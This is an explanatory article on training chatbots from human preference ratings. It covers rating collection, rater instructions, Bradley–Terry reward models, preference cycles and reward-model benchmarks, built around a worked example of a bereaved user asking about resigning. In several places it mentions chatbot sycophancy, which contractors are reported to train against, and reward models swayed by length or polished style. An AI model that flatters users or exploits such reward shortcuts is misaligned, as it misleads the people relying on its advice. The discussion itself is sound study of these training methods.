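# Training chatbots on human preference ratings when answer quality cannot be measured

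## Why open-ended conversation has no score to train on

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are neural networks that take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers build a language model by training it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This model can continue almost any document, but answering a person well is a different task, so developers add a second phase of training to push the model towards the kind of answer they want. For much of everyday conversation, they rely on preference-based fine-tuning, in which people choose the better of two answers to the same message and training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement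 Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

Reinforcement learning treats a chatbot as a policy, which is a probability distribution over the answers it might give to a message. The chatbot produces an answer, the answer receives a score called the reward, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher rewards. What the chatbot learns therefore depends on where the reward comes from.

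### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks the number is easy to get. If the prompt is 17 × 24, a program can compare the last line of the answer with 408. If the prompt asks for code that sorts a list, a program can run the code on a few lists and look at the results. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write this verifiable reward for a prompt x and a response y as

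r(x, y) = 1 if the final answer in y matches the reference answer a(x), and 0 otherwise.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists formal proofs, factual questions that a database can settle, and games with a winner as tasks whose results can be checked. Such checks can still reward wrong answers. Code can pass every test and fail in a case that no test covers, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a search system graded on word overlap with the right answer can earn credit for extracting the wrong passage. But for arithmetic and well-tested code, passing the check usually means the answer is right.

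Suppose a user whose mother died two months ago asks whether to resign from her job. Answer A is long and warm. After several sentences of condolence, it continues: "Grief shows us what matters. You deserve time to heal, and if your heart is telling you to leave, trust it." Answer B is shorter: "I'm sorry about your mother. What would you live on if you left? You could ask for a few months' leave first, and still resign afterwards."

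A program can't score either of these by matching it to a reference answer, because none exists. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties of such open-ended tasks: no automatic verifier of overall quality, several requirements to satisfy at once, and many valid responses. All three hold here. A good answer should be kind, correct about leave and money, and useful for the decision, and many different answers could meet those requirements. An answer can also do well on one requirement and badly on another. Answer A probably gives more comfort, while answer B gives more help with the rent. This is why *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) argues against collapsing different failures into one common outcome.

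### What imitation leaves out

The obvious way round the missing score is to show the model good answers. In supervised fine-tuning, people write example answers and the model learns to predict them, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training raises the log-probability of each example,

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where π is the policy and yₜ is the token at position t. This works well for teaching a model to reply at all, in a suitable tone and format. A model with enough such training could produce either answer A or answer B.

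Training on examples doesn't measure which answer is better, though. It only gives each answer a probability, which measures how typical the answer is of the examples. If the people who wrote the examples tended to endorse whatever the user was leaning towards, answer A gets the higher probability, regardless of how it affects her savings. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) adds that the training objective does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. Inventing a legal right to six months' paid leave and writing "job" where the example has "work" both count as departures from the example text. The objective also rewards the model for reproducing every example, including the poor ones.

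The same team, at OpenAI, tested how often a supervised model gave higher probability to whichever of two summaries people preferred. For pairs from the team's best systems, the model matched people's preferences half the time or less, no better than chance. A larger supervised model did not reliably do better.

### Scores from word overlap and from formulas

Dialogue researchers had met the problem some years earlier and had tried to build a score by hand. One approach came from machine translation, where the standard score, BLEU, counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a human reference. METEOR also gives credit for synonyms, and ROUGE, from summarisation, finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. All three assume that a good output resembles the reference, which is a strange assumption for conversation. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016),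 in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give an example in which a friend suggests seeing a film. The reference reply declines and proposes something active. A reply that agrees and mentions a new film about Turing is just as sensible, but its BLEU score is 0.

Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by asking 25 volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5 for how reasonable they were in context. They excluded two volunteers whose ratings agreed poorly with the rest. There were five replies to each of 40 conversations, 20 from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each automatic score and the human ratings, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

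| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 (sequences of up to two words) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 (sequences of up to four words) | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of averaged word meanings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On Ubuntu, none of the automatic scores correlated reliably with human ratings. Scores that compare word meanings instead of exact words did no better, and one of their errors involved a situation like the bereaved user's. Someone writes that they have never felt so sad, and the candidate reply is "i'm just so happy for you". The reply got high meaning-based scores, probably because "happy" is treated as close in meaning to "welcome", a word in the reference reply.

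A hundred replies per dataset is a small sample, and the last row slightly overstates how well the raters agreed, since it compares two groups of about a dozen people. Individual pairs of raters agreed only moderately. The task was also easy, because one reply in five was a random line from another conversation. That makes the failure of the automatic scores look worse. It also means we can't learn much about answers A and B from the 0.95. Both are reasonable, and a rater judging only whether they were reasonable might give each a 5.

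Another approach was to write down what makes a conversation good and train on the formula. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, started from chatbots that had learned by imitating film subtitles and had drifted towards "I don't know", a reply that is common in the data and fits almost anything. Their reward for each turn was

r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃.

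The term r₁ is high when the next reply is unlikely to be one of eight listed dull replies. r₂ is high when a speaker's turn differs in meaning from that speaker's previous turn, and r₃ is high when a turn and the conversation before it are each likely given the other. Two copies of the chatbot then talked to each other, and training raised the sum of the three terms.

Raters preferred the resulting five-turn conversations to those of an earlier system by 72% to 12%, but on single replies the margin was only 40% to 36%. So the formula produced conversations that kept going, with individual replies about as good as before. In some conversations, the two copies repeatedly asked each other's name and age, because r₂ penalised only a repeat of the speaker's last turn and not longer loops. Answer B would probably do well on r₁ because it contains a question, and a foolish question would do equally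 well. Li and colleagues concede that no hand-written reward can cover what makes an ideal conversation, and that ideally the reward would come from people.

### Comparing instead of scoring

People cannot score everything a reinforcement learning system does, because it may need thousands of hours of experience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by collecting a small number of human judgements and training a second network to predict them. They worked with simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called a tie or said that the two could not be compared. The second network turned these choices into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that links the chance of winning a comparison to the difference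 between hidden scores. The system trained on the predicted scores, and raters then compared new clips of its behaviour.

Human comparisons are attractive because people can recognise behaviour they could neither demonstrate nor put into a formula. A backflip is hard to define in terms of joint angles, and no human can show a one-legged robot how to do one, but anyone can see which of two clips looks more like a backflip. The robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which Christiano and colleagues made themselves in less than an hour. They used comparisons rather than absolute scores because they found people much more consistent at comparing.

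The researchers could also check the method, because the standard robot tasks have a true score, which they hid from the system. Training on 700 human comparisons came close to the results of training on that score directly. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and in one game the system never got past the first level. Conversation doesn't allow this check because it has no true score. The rater also can't see most of what matters about answer A, because it happens to the user months later, whereas a two-second clip shows everything that matters about a backflip.

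Extending the method to text took a few years. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used 60,000 human judgements to train summarisers that were mostly "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred their summaries to human-written ones, but not to the first three sentences of the article. For the 2020 work, OpenAI supervised its raters much more closely. It collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, fitted a reward model to them (a network that gives any summary a single score) and trained the summariser to raise that score. Summaries are a sensible middle step between backflips and advice, because no formula captures a good one but the rater can read the post and see what is missing.

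People preferred the new model's summaries to the original posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. Some of the gain came from length, because raters liked longer summaries and the models learned to write them. For the largest model, correcting for this lowers the preference rate from 70% to 65%. Stiennon and colleagues did not test spending the same money on carefully written examples for a model to imitate, so the result does not quite settle whether preference training is better than imitation. They named dialogue as a possible next use. Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the method to general written requests, which produced InstructGPT.

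Since then, verifiable rewards have driven much of the progress in reasoning, and training on mathematics also improves open-ended conversation to some extent. Yin and colleagues trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests on which an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of a fixed rival model. The untrained model won 4.3% of the time. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised this to 29.9%, and training on chat prompts with a reward model raised it to 61.2%. A copy that only imitated 5,000 chat examples scored 2.6%, though that result comes from one small dataset. The comparison is a little circular, since the reward model was trained on preferences and the benchmark is also scored by preference, but nobody has a measure of conversation that avoids this problem.

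### Taste, hidden quality and disagreement

"No score" covers three different situations, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

Some differences between answers are matters of taste. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better. Readers can prefer either poem without being wrong. Whether the bereaved user would rather read several warm paragraphs or a few plain sentences is also a matter of taste, and she is the authority on it.

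Other differences are real but hard to see. Suppose answer A also assured her that she could claim unemployment benefit after resigning. That claim is either true or false where she lives, but a rater with two minutes for the comparison may not know which. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* mentions questions whose answers would take a person a lot of research to verify, and proposes giving raters tools to help. Because these questions have a right answer, better information brings the rater closer to the right judgement.

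Quality can also be contested, meaning that informed people disagree and no test settles the matter. One grief counsellor may think a chatbot should support a recently bereaved woman in her own decision, while another may think it should slow down any step she cannot take back, even if both know all the facts. OpenAI acknowledges that its method can train a model towards a defined behaviour but cannot determine what that behaviour should be. A developer could average the two counsellors' ratings, but the result would depend on whom it had hired.

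A single preference comparison records that a rater picked answer A, but not whether she liked the tone, believed the claim about benefits or thinks that chatbots should back people's decisions. Rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, are one attempt to separate these reasons.

Developers fine-tune a language model on written examples, have it produce pairs of answers, and ask raters to choose between them. They then train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model, with a penalty that keeps it close to the fine-tuned version.

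## How human judgements of answers are collected

### One rating task, from prompt to record

A rating task starts with a prompt. Sometimes raters make up prompts while they chat with the model. Otherwise the developer buys prompts or takes them from real conversations, which are the most likely source of the bereaved user's question.

The developer then needs two answers. Sampling twice from the same model usually gives two different texts, and the developer can also sample one answer from each of two versions of a model. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, recommends using the model in training or a closely related one. Each family of models has its own habits, and judgements of another family's answers are less useful for changing them. Sometimes the two answers barely differ, unlike answers A and B, which are unusually easy to tell apart. To show how noisy choices between similar answers can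 be, Lambert shows two answers with almost the same content that he got from two test versions of ChatGPT.

Developers rarely publish the details of what raters fill in. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) does so for a public data set that the chip maker NVIDIA commissioned from the labelling company Scale AI. The rater reads a prompt and two answers and rates each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Next, the rater picks a number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers left out zero to prevent neutral ratings, but a rater can declare both answers too bad to compare. Finally, the rater writes down a reason for the preference. For the bereaved user's question, one rater's record might contain the prompt, both answers, a helpfulness mark of 3 for A and 4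 for B, a preference of 1 (B is slightly better) and the sentence "B asks about money."

The order of the answers may slightly affect which one raters prefer. Raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, though stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

Most tasks were each done by three to five people working independently. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair and rounded the result to a whole number. They discarded a tenth of the tasks because even those three judgements were more than two points apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. The raters agreed much more on the remaining 7,118 pairs than on the raw data, as one would expect after removing the disputes.

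This cleaning removes real differences of opinion along with careless clicks. Suppose two raters slightly prefer A for its support and a third slightly prefers B for its questions. Their judgements are −1, −1 and 1, the average rounds to zero, and the pair never reaches the reward model.

### What each format records

The same rater could judge A and B in several ways, and each way loses something.

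| Format | What a rater might enter | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating | A: 4 out of 5, B: 4 out of 5 | Which answer the rater would pick |
| Pairwise choice | B | How much better B is, and whether either is any good |
| Graded choice | B is slightly better | Whether either is any good |
| Ranking of several answers | B, C, A, D | The size of the gaps |
| Written reason | "A never asks about money" | Whatever the rater didn't think to mention |

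Most developers train on relative judgements and keep ratings, if they collect them, as extra information. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a comparison is often better than the alternative without being correct. If both answers gave the bereaved user false information about unemployment benefit, the rater would still choose one of them.

Ranking produces more comparisons from each prompt. A rater who puts k answers in order implicitly makes k(k − 1)/2 pairwise choices, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. But all 36 come from one person's reading of one prompt, so they provide less information than 36 choices by different people on different prompts.

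Wang and colleagues had both ratings and graded choices for the same answers, so they could compare the two formats. The formats mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two answers' helpfulness ratings and the strength of the preference. But when two answers had the same rating, raters still consistently leaned towards one of them 45.5% of the time, a preference that a five-point scale is too coarse to pick up. In early experiments, the researchers also converted ratings into choices by subtracting one rating from the other, but the resulting reward models were comparatively poor.

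They then trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from the same language model, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is already marked as better.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring their strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, with "much better" weighing three times as much as "slightly better" | 92.7 |
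| Helpfulness ratings first, then weighted choices | 93.7 |
| Choices, which the model learned to write out as text | 90.0 |
| Written reasons followed by choices, also as text | 88.1 |

The gap between ratings and weighted choices is too small to mean much on a test of this size. Knowing the strength of a preference seems to help, although using it another way, by requiring a wider score gap for a stronger preference, left the overall result at 91.5. Combining ratings and choices worked best. Surprisingly, learning to explain a choice made the model worse at choosing (last row). Reasons can still be useful to people who inspect the data, which is partly why the researchers collected them. I'd be cautious about applying any of this to advice on grief, since many RewardBench pairs compare a correct solution with an incorrect one, or a refusal with compliance with an unsafe request.

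Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over ratings because people made them more consistently. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether this held for text by having 33 computer science students judge replies. They took 720 conversations, each with two possible replies, from a data set that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, released in 2022. Two students judged each conversation. Each student judged 40 conversations twice, once by rating each reply from 1 to 5 and once by choosing the better reply and stating how much better it was. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

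The students agreed with each other about equally well when rating answers and when comparing them (weighted kappa was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A student's ratings implied the same verdict as that student's direct choice only 60% of the time. In most of the other cases, the student had called a tie in one format but not the other, but in 12% the two formats gave opposite verdicts.

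The format also affected which conversations divided people. Only about a quarter of the conversations that produced strong disagreement in one format did so in the other. Some of the disagreement over answers A and B might come from the rating form. But with two students per conversation, a single careless mark could create a strong disagreement, so chance probably explains part of the low overlap.

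Dsouza and Kovatchev also replaced the students with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In one version, a model's preferred reply was the one to which it assigned the higher probability. The models agreed strongly with each other but only moderately with the students, and they rarely disagreed about the conversations that had divided the students. The agreement between models is less impressive because three of the five pairs consisted of a model and its own fine-tuned version.

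### InstructGPT and Anthropic's dialogues

OpenAI's data set for InstructGPT was one of two from 2022 that set the pattern for later work. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used some 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers, to train the reward model. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers to every prompt would produce about 200,000 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine would produce almost 1.2 million. According to Dsouza and Kovatchev, the contractors also judged answers on a dozen points, including toxicity and invented facts. These judgements were binary except for overall quality, which was rated from 1 to 7.

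Anthropic built its data set from live conversations. A rater asked the model for help, received two replies, indicated on an eight-step scale which was better, and continued the conversation from there. In a separate set of conversations, raters tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The initial collection held about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The scale had no middle option, so raters could not call a tie. Anthropic reduced each judgement to a win or loss before training on it.

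InstructGPT contractors usually had to guess what a stranger wanted, whereas Anthropic's raters had asked the questions themselves and knew. Knowing this may help raters judge the replies, but people who have just stated an opinion may also favour the reply that agrees with it. Lambert mentions a question inspired by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Separating the roles might reduce sycophancy, but it makes live conversations impractical because the person writing the next message has to wait for someone else's verdict.

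### Judging a reply without the rest of the conversation

Developers usually collect a preference only on the last reply in a conversation. The rater may have read everything before that reply but sees nothing after it. This puts answer B at a disadvantage, because answer A offers comfort immediately, while answer B's question about money is useful only once the user replies and the chatbot uses the information.

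Results can depend heavily on whether people judge whole conversations or single replies. The film-subtitle chatbot of Li and colleagues had a wide lead on whole conversations and almost none on single replies. Problems that build up slowly are also hard to catch one reply at a time. For example, a chatbot could agree with the user slightly more at every turn without any single reply looking much worse than the alternative.

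Asking raters to choose a reply at every turn, as Anthropic did, helps to some extent. The conversation continues from the chosen reply, so the rater sees where it leads, but not where the rejected reply would have led. Developers also commonly split these conversations into one training example per turn, and Lambert warns that doing this carelessly can bias the data.

Comparing two complete conversations would avoid the problem, but the rater would have far more to read, and someone would have to play the user in both because the conversations diverge after the first reply. If a conversation ended badly, the rater also couldn't tell from the ending which reply caused it.

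### Project Lily

OpenAI still relies on people to judge answers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked internal documents, that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate and critique the chatbot's replies. The documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop writing as though it were a person.

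The contractors see no usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it admits that some gets through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that contractors can also see a summary of the user's "memories", which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. Showing the summary harms privacy but probably improves the ratings, because a contractor who knew that the bereaved user had asked about rent arrears in March could better judge whether answer B's question about money was necessary. Anthropic told 404 Media, the site that published Cox's report, that it also uses human review.

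Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) draws on the same reporting and gives more detail on the instructions. Contractors check whether a reply answers the prompt, and look for condescension, emojis, sycophancy and "AI-speak". Under these instructions, ChatGPT may say that it found some information, but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". The work pays more than $50 an hour. One contractor called it "very rote" and complained that the rules keep changing and often conflict.

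Tech Times UK also reports that these contractors flag only obvious factual mistakes, and infers that other teams check accuracy. If the report is right, the contractors would probably miss a false but plausible claim about unemployment benefit in answer A. A good rating from this project would mean that a reply had the right manner and addressed the question, which is a narrower judgement than "this is the better answer".

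### Who writes the instructions

When a developer buys ratings from a vendor, the two agree on instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. In his example of a contract worth about $500,000, the ratings arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. The early weeks are mostly for calibration, and the developer expects to discard more of their data.

Developers differ in how much they leave to the rater's judgement. Anthropic mostly let its 2022 raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor could therefore rank the same two answers one way for training and another way for the final evaluation.

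The Project Lily rules go further and settle some matters that look like personal taste. Suppose answer A began, "I know what it's like to lose a mother." The rules forbid this, even though the contractor and the user might both find it comforting. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn OpenAI's policy on how a chatbot should talk about itself, regardless of what the contractors like. There is a good case for such a policy, since a language model has never lost a mother and the tastes of a few hundred contractors have no special authority. But the resulting data are not evidence that people dislike this kind of sympathy.

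Rules can also conflict. One contractor might mark answer B down as condescending because it asks a grieving adult what she would live on, while another might mark answer A down as sycophantic because it tells her to trust her heart. Without instructions on which fault is worse, the choice between A and B again depends on each contractor's personal judgement.

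## How a reward model is fitted to comparisons

Most of what a rater records is not used to train the reward model. Each training example usually contains only a prompt, the answer the rater chose and the answer the rater rejected. From thousands of these examples, the developer wants to derive a function that takes a prompt and one answer and returns a score, even for answers that no rater has seen.

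Developers usually build the reward model from a language model. They remove the last layer, which assigns a probability to each possible next token, and replace it with a layer that outputs one number. The rest of the network keeps what it learned from text, so it doesn't have to learn English from the comparisons.

### From scores to predicted choices

The Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a prediction about raters. For answers A and B to the same prompt,

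P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

P is the predicted probability that a rater picks A, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. When the scores are equal, P is one half. As A's score rises further above B's, P approaches 1 without reaching it.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A, the warm one that backs resigning, a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%, of raters will choose A.

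Training starts from nearly arbitrary scores and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the predictions resemble the real choices. The loss, which training tries to lower, is for one comparison

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer),

where log is the natural logarithm. If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater chose B, to which the model gave only a 31% chance, the loss is 1.17.

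If the rater chose B, the training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This might raise B's score to 0.5 and lower A's to 1.1, which would reduce the predicted probability that the rater prefers A from 69% to 65%. The update is scaled by 0.69, the probability the model had given to the answer the rater rejected. If the rater had chosen A, the update would have gone the other way and been scaled by only 0.31. Because all prompts share the same weights, the update also changes the scores of other answers that resemble B. This lets the model generalise, but one comparison can't show whether the rater chose B because it asked about money or because it was short.

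If 69 out of 100 raters choose A, 69 pushes of 0.31 towards A cancel 31 pushes of 0.69 towards B, and the scores settle. Most pairs in real data have only one verdict, though, so there is no opposing push. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, and a large network can memorise the verdicts, so developers have traditionally gone through the data only once. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a second pass can help, and eight of its eighteen best reward models had one.

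When raters rank several answers, the developer must also choose which pairs to train on. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, tried three options on rankings of five role-play replies. Training only on adjacent replies did not converge reliably, which they attribute to weak and inconsistent signals from replies of similar quality. Comparing the best and worst replies with the others worked better, as did using all ten pairs.

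### What the comparisons leave open

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question. The developer could therefore add 100 to the score of every answer to the bereaved user's question, and subtract 7 from the score of every answer to a question about pasta, without changing any prediction. So a score of 1.2 doesn't mean that answer A is good, or that it is better than an answer to the pasta question that scores 0.9.

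The scale has no unit of quality either. A gap of 1 between two scores means raters favour the higher-scoring answer by odds of about 2.7 to 1, so the gap measures how predictable their choice is. Nearly every rater would prefer answer B to a copy of it with three spelling mistakes, which could produce a gap of 3. If raters split evenly on whether to encourage her to resign, the gap between A and B would be 0, although she could lose her home by following the wrong one.

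Comparisons also have to link the answers together. Suppose a model has a separate adjustable score for each answer, and raters compare warm answers only with other warm answers and practical answers only with other practical ones. The developer could then raise or lower all the warm answers' scores by the same amount without changing the model's predictions for those comparisons. A neural network would still produce some gap between the two groups, based on features they share, but no rater would have confirmed it.

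In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) call this property connectivity and measure it on real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four data sets and tested them on general requests from UltraFeedback, one of the four. The model trained on UltraFeedback got 82.2% of the test pairs right, and the one trained on Anthropic's 2022 dialogues got 74.0%. Anthropic's data produced score gaps almost as large as UltraFeedback's, but its connectivity to the test pairs was little more than a third as high, probably because it concentrates on safety. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these percentages measure agreement with that model and not directly with people.

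### When no single score fits

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has one hidden score, the same for all raters, and that each choice between two answers depends on the difference between their scores, plus independent random noise. These assumptions limit the patterns of preference the model can represent. If 69% of raters prefer A to B and 69% prefer B to a third answer C, the two score gaps of 0.8 add up to 1.6, and the model must predict that 83% prefer A to C.

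It also rules out cycles, as Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, point out. Let answer C suggest going part-time, and suppose three raters rank the answers as follows:

- first rater: A, B, C
- second rater: B, C, A
- third rater: C, A, B

Two out of three raters prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, since A would have to score higher than itself. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, giving all three answers the same score minimizes the loss, which predicts a 50% split for every pair. The cycle comes from pooling raters who want different things, even though each of them is careful and consistent.

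Pukdee and colleagues ask what training recovers in such cases. They start from the observed preferences, meaning the share of comparisons between two answers that each one wins, and work out when a score can represent them. One sufficient condition is that, for a given prompt, the winning and losing answers are independent draws from two separate pools. The right score for an answer is then

r = log(p₊ / p₋),

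where p₊ is its probability in the pool of winners and p₋ its probability in the pool of losers. Conversely, any preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model could have come from two such pools. A developer who creates each winner by editing the loser, for instance by deleting a false claim from answer A, breaks the independence, and the model may then be a poor fit.

When no set of scores fits the preferences exactly, training converges on the closest Bradley–Terry approximation. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the observed and predicted preferences. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The average weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data, so the choice of which pairs to send to raters affects the scores. Suppose that, in the example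 above, raters compared A with B ten times as often as they compared either with C. The best fit would then predict that 64% prefer A to B, which is nearly right, but that only 43% prefer C to A, when the true figure is 67%. The reward model would therefore rank A above C, although most raters prefer C.

More data does not help with this. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues trained on up to 131,072 comparisons, once with preferences that fit the model and once with preferences altered not to fit it. The scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the preferences fit the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when they didn't.

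### Comparing two answers directly

One alternative to scoring each answer separately is a pairwise model, which takes both answers as input and outputs the probability that one is preferred to the other. In Koriyama and Liang's notation, this probability depends on a function U(x, y) of both answers, and the Bradley–Terry model is the special case where U is the score of y minus the score of x. Without that restriction, U could reproduce all three two-thirds majorities in the cycle.

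It is hard to use because reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. Nash learning from human feedback treats the problem as a game and looks for a policy whose answers do well even against those of the strongest rival policy. Koriyama and Liang instead propose repeatedly moving from the current answer to a new one, favouring answers that people prefer to the current one. They prove that both methods give almost the same result as ordinary RLHF when preferences lie close to a single scale. Nash learning and ordinary RLHF can also agree when preferences form a cycle. In the example, if the reference model is equally likely to produce A, B and C, then by symmetry both would leave that mixture unchanged.

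### Reasoning before judging

A generative reward model writes an assessment and then gives a verdict or a score. Some compare two answers, and others score one at a time. For the bereaved user's question, a model that compares answers might list the criteria "acknowledges the loss", "deals with money" and "leaves the decision to her", identify which answer does better on each, and pick a winner.

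Developers often train such models by rewarding them for picking the answer that raters preferred. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* that this allows a model to pick the winner from a superficial cue such as length and then write reasons to match. They added two training signals. Good example rubrics guided the choice of criteria, and a separate model judged the two answers on one criterion at a time, without seeing the overall verdict. They tested the result on HelpSteer3, a data set with detailed human feedback.

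| Training | Correct winner | Correct verdicts on individual criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating written assessments | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Then rewarding the correct winner | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| Then rewarding the winner and the verdicts on criteria, with example rubrics | 76.7% | 65.8% |

In the second row, the model became better at choosing but worse at giving reasons. Even in the last row, about a third of the verdicts on criteria disagreed with the reference. Another language model had extracted that reference from the human feedback, and it may contain errors. A reward model's written reason is therefore weak evidence of why one answer beat another.

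Models that compare two answers don't fit easily into reinforcement learning, and models that mark one answer at a time normally need to learn from human marks, which are expensive and noisy. *PaTaRM*, by Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), avoids both problems by using only pairwise choices to train a model that marks single answers. The model draws up criteria for the prompt and marks each answer several times. Suppose a rater chose B, and the model gave B marks of 7, 6 and 8 (average 7) and A marks of 6, 7 and 5 (average 6). Training rewards each of B's marks that is above A's average (the 7 and the 8) and each of A's marks that is below B's average (the 6 and the 5).

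Jian and colleagues also trained ordinary Bradley–Terry models on the same data, starting from the same language models. At 8 billion parameters, the Bradley–Terry model scored 86.3% on RewardBench, the more familiar test, and PaTaRM scored 84.3%. RM-Bench varies the style of the answers to test whether a reward model rates a polished wrong answer above a plain correct one. PaTaRM scored 78.7% there and the Bradley–Terry model scored 70.3%, so the Bradley–Terry model was more easily misled by style. The larger models showed the same pattern.

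### Accuracy on pairs the model has not seen

To test a reward model, researchers hold some pairs out of training and count how often the model gives the higher score to the answer people chose. The result depends on which pairs they keep. If 31% of raters prefer answer B to answer A, a model that scores A higher will disagree with about 31% of individual verdicts, however good it is. Benchmarks mostly avoid this by dropping pairs on which people disagree, so high accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show that the model can handle disputed pairs.

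RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, has become too easy for the best models. Malik and colleagues replaced it with RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished messages from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. The six categories are factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties. Ties are requests with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on them if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the gaps among the right ones.

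Ding and colleagues built RoleRMBench for subjective dialogue. The two items in each test pair have the same character description and conversation but different last replies. Three annotators with postgraduate training in language technology compared the replies on qualities such as storytelling, consistency of character and appeal. A pair stayed in the benchmark only if one reply was better in some respect and no worse in any other. This rule excludes pairs like A and B, where each answer is better at something.

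*RMGAP*, by Zhou and Li (2026), tests whether a reward model adapts to what a user asks for. Each question has four answers in different styles, and each answer is paired with a prompt that makes it the best choice. In one prompt, for example, the user asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and in another, for an explanation to use in a workshop for teenagers.

| Benchmark | Task | Chance | Best general-purpose reward model |
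|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Correct answer against a subtly wrong one | 50% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | One good answer among four | 25% | 84.1% |
| RoleRMBench | Better of two role-play replies | 50% | 70.6% |
| RMGAP | Best-suited of four styles | 25% | 49.3% |

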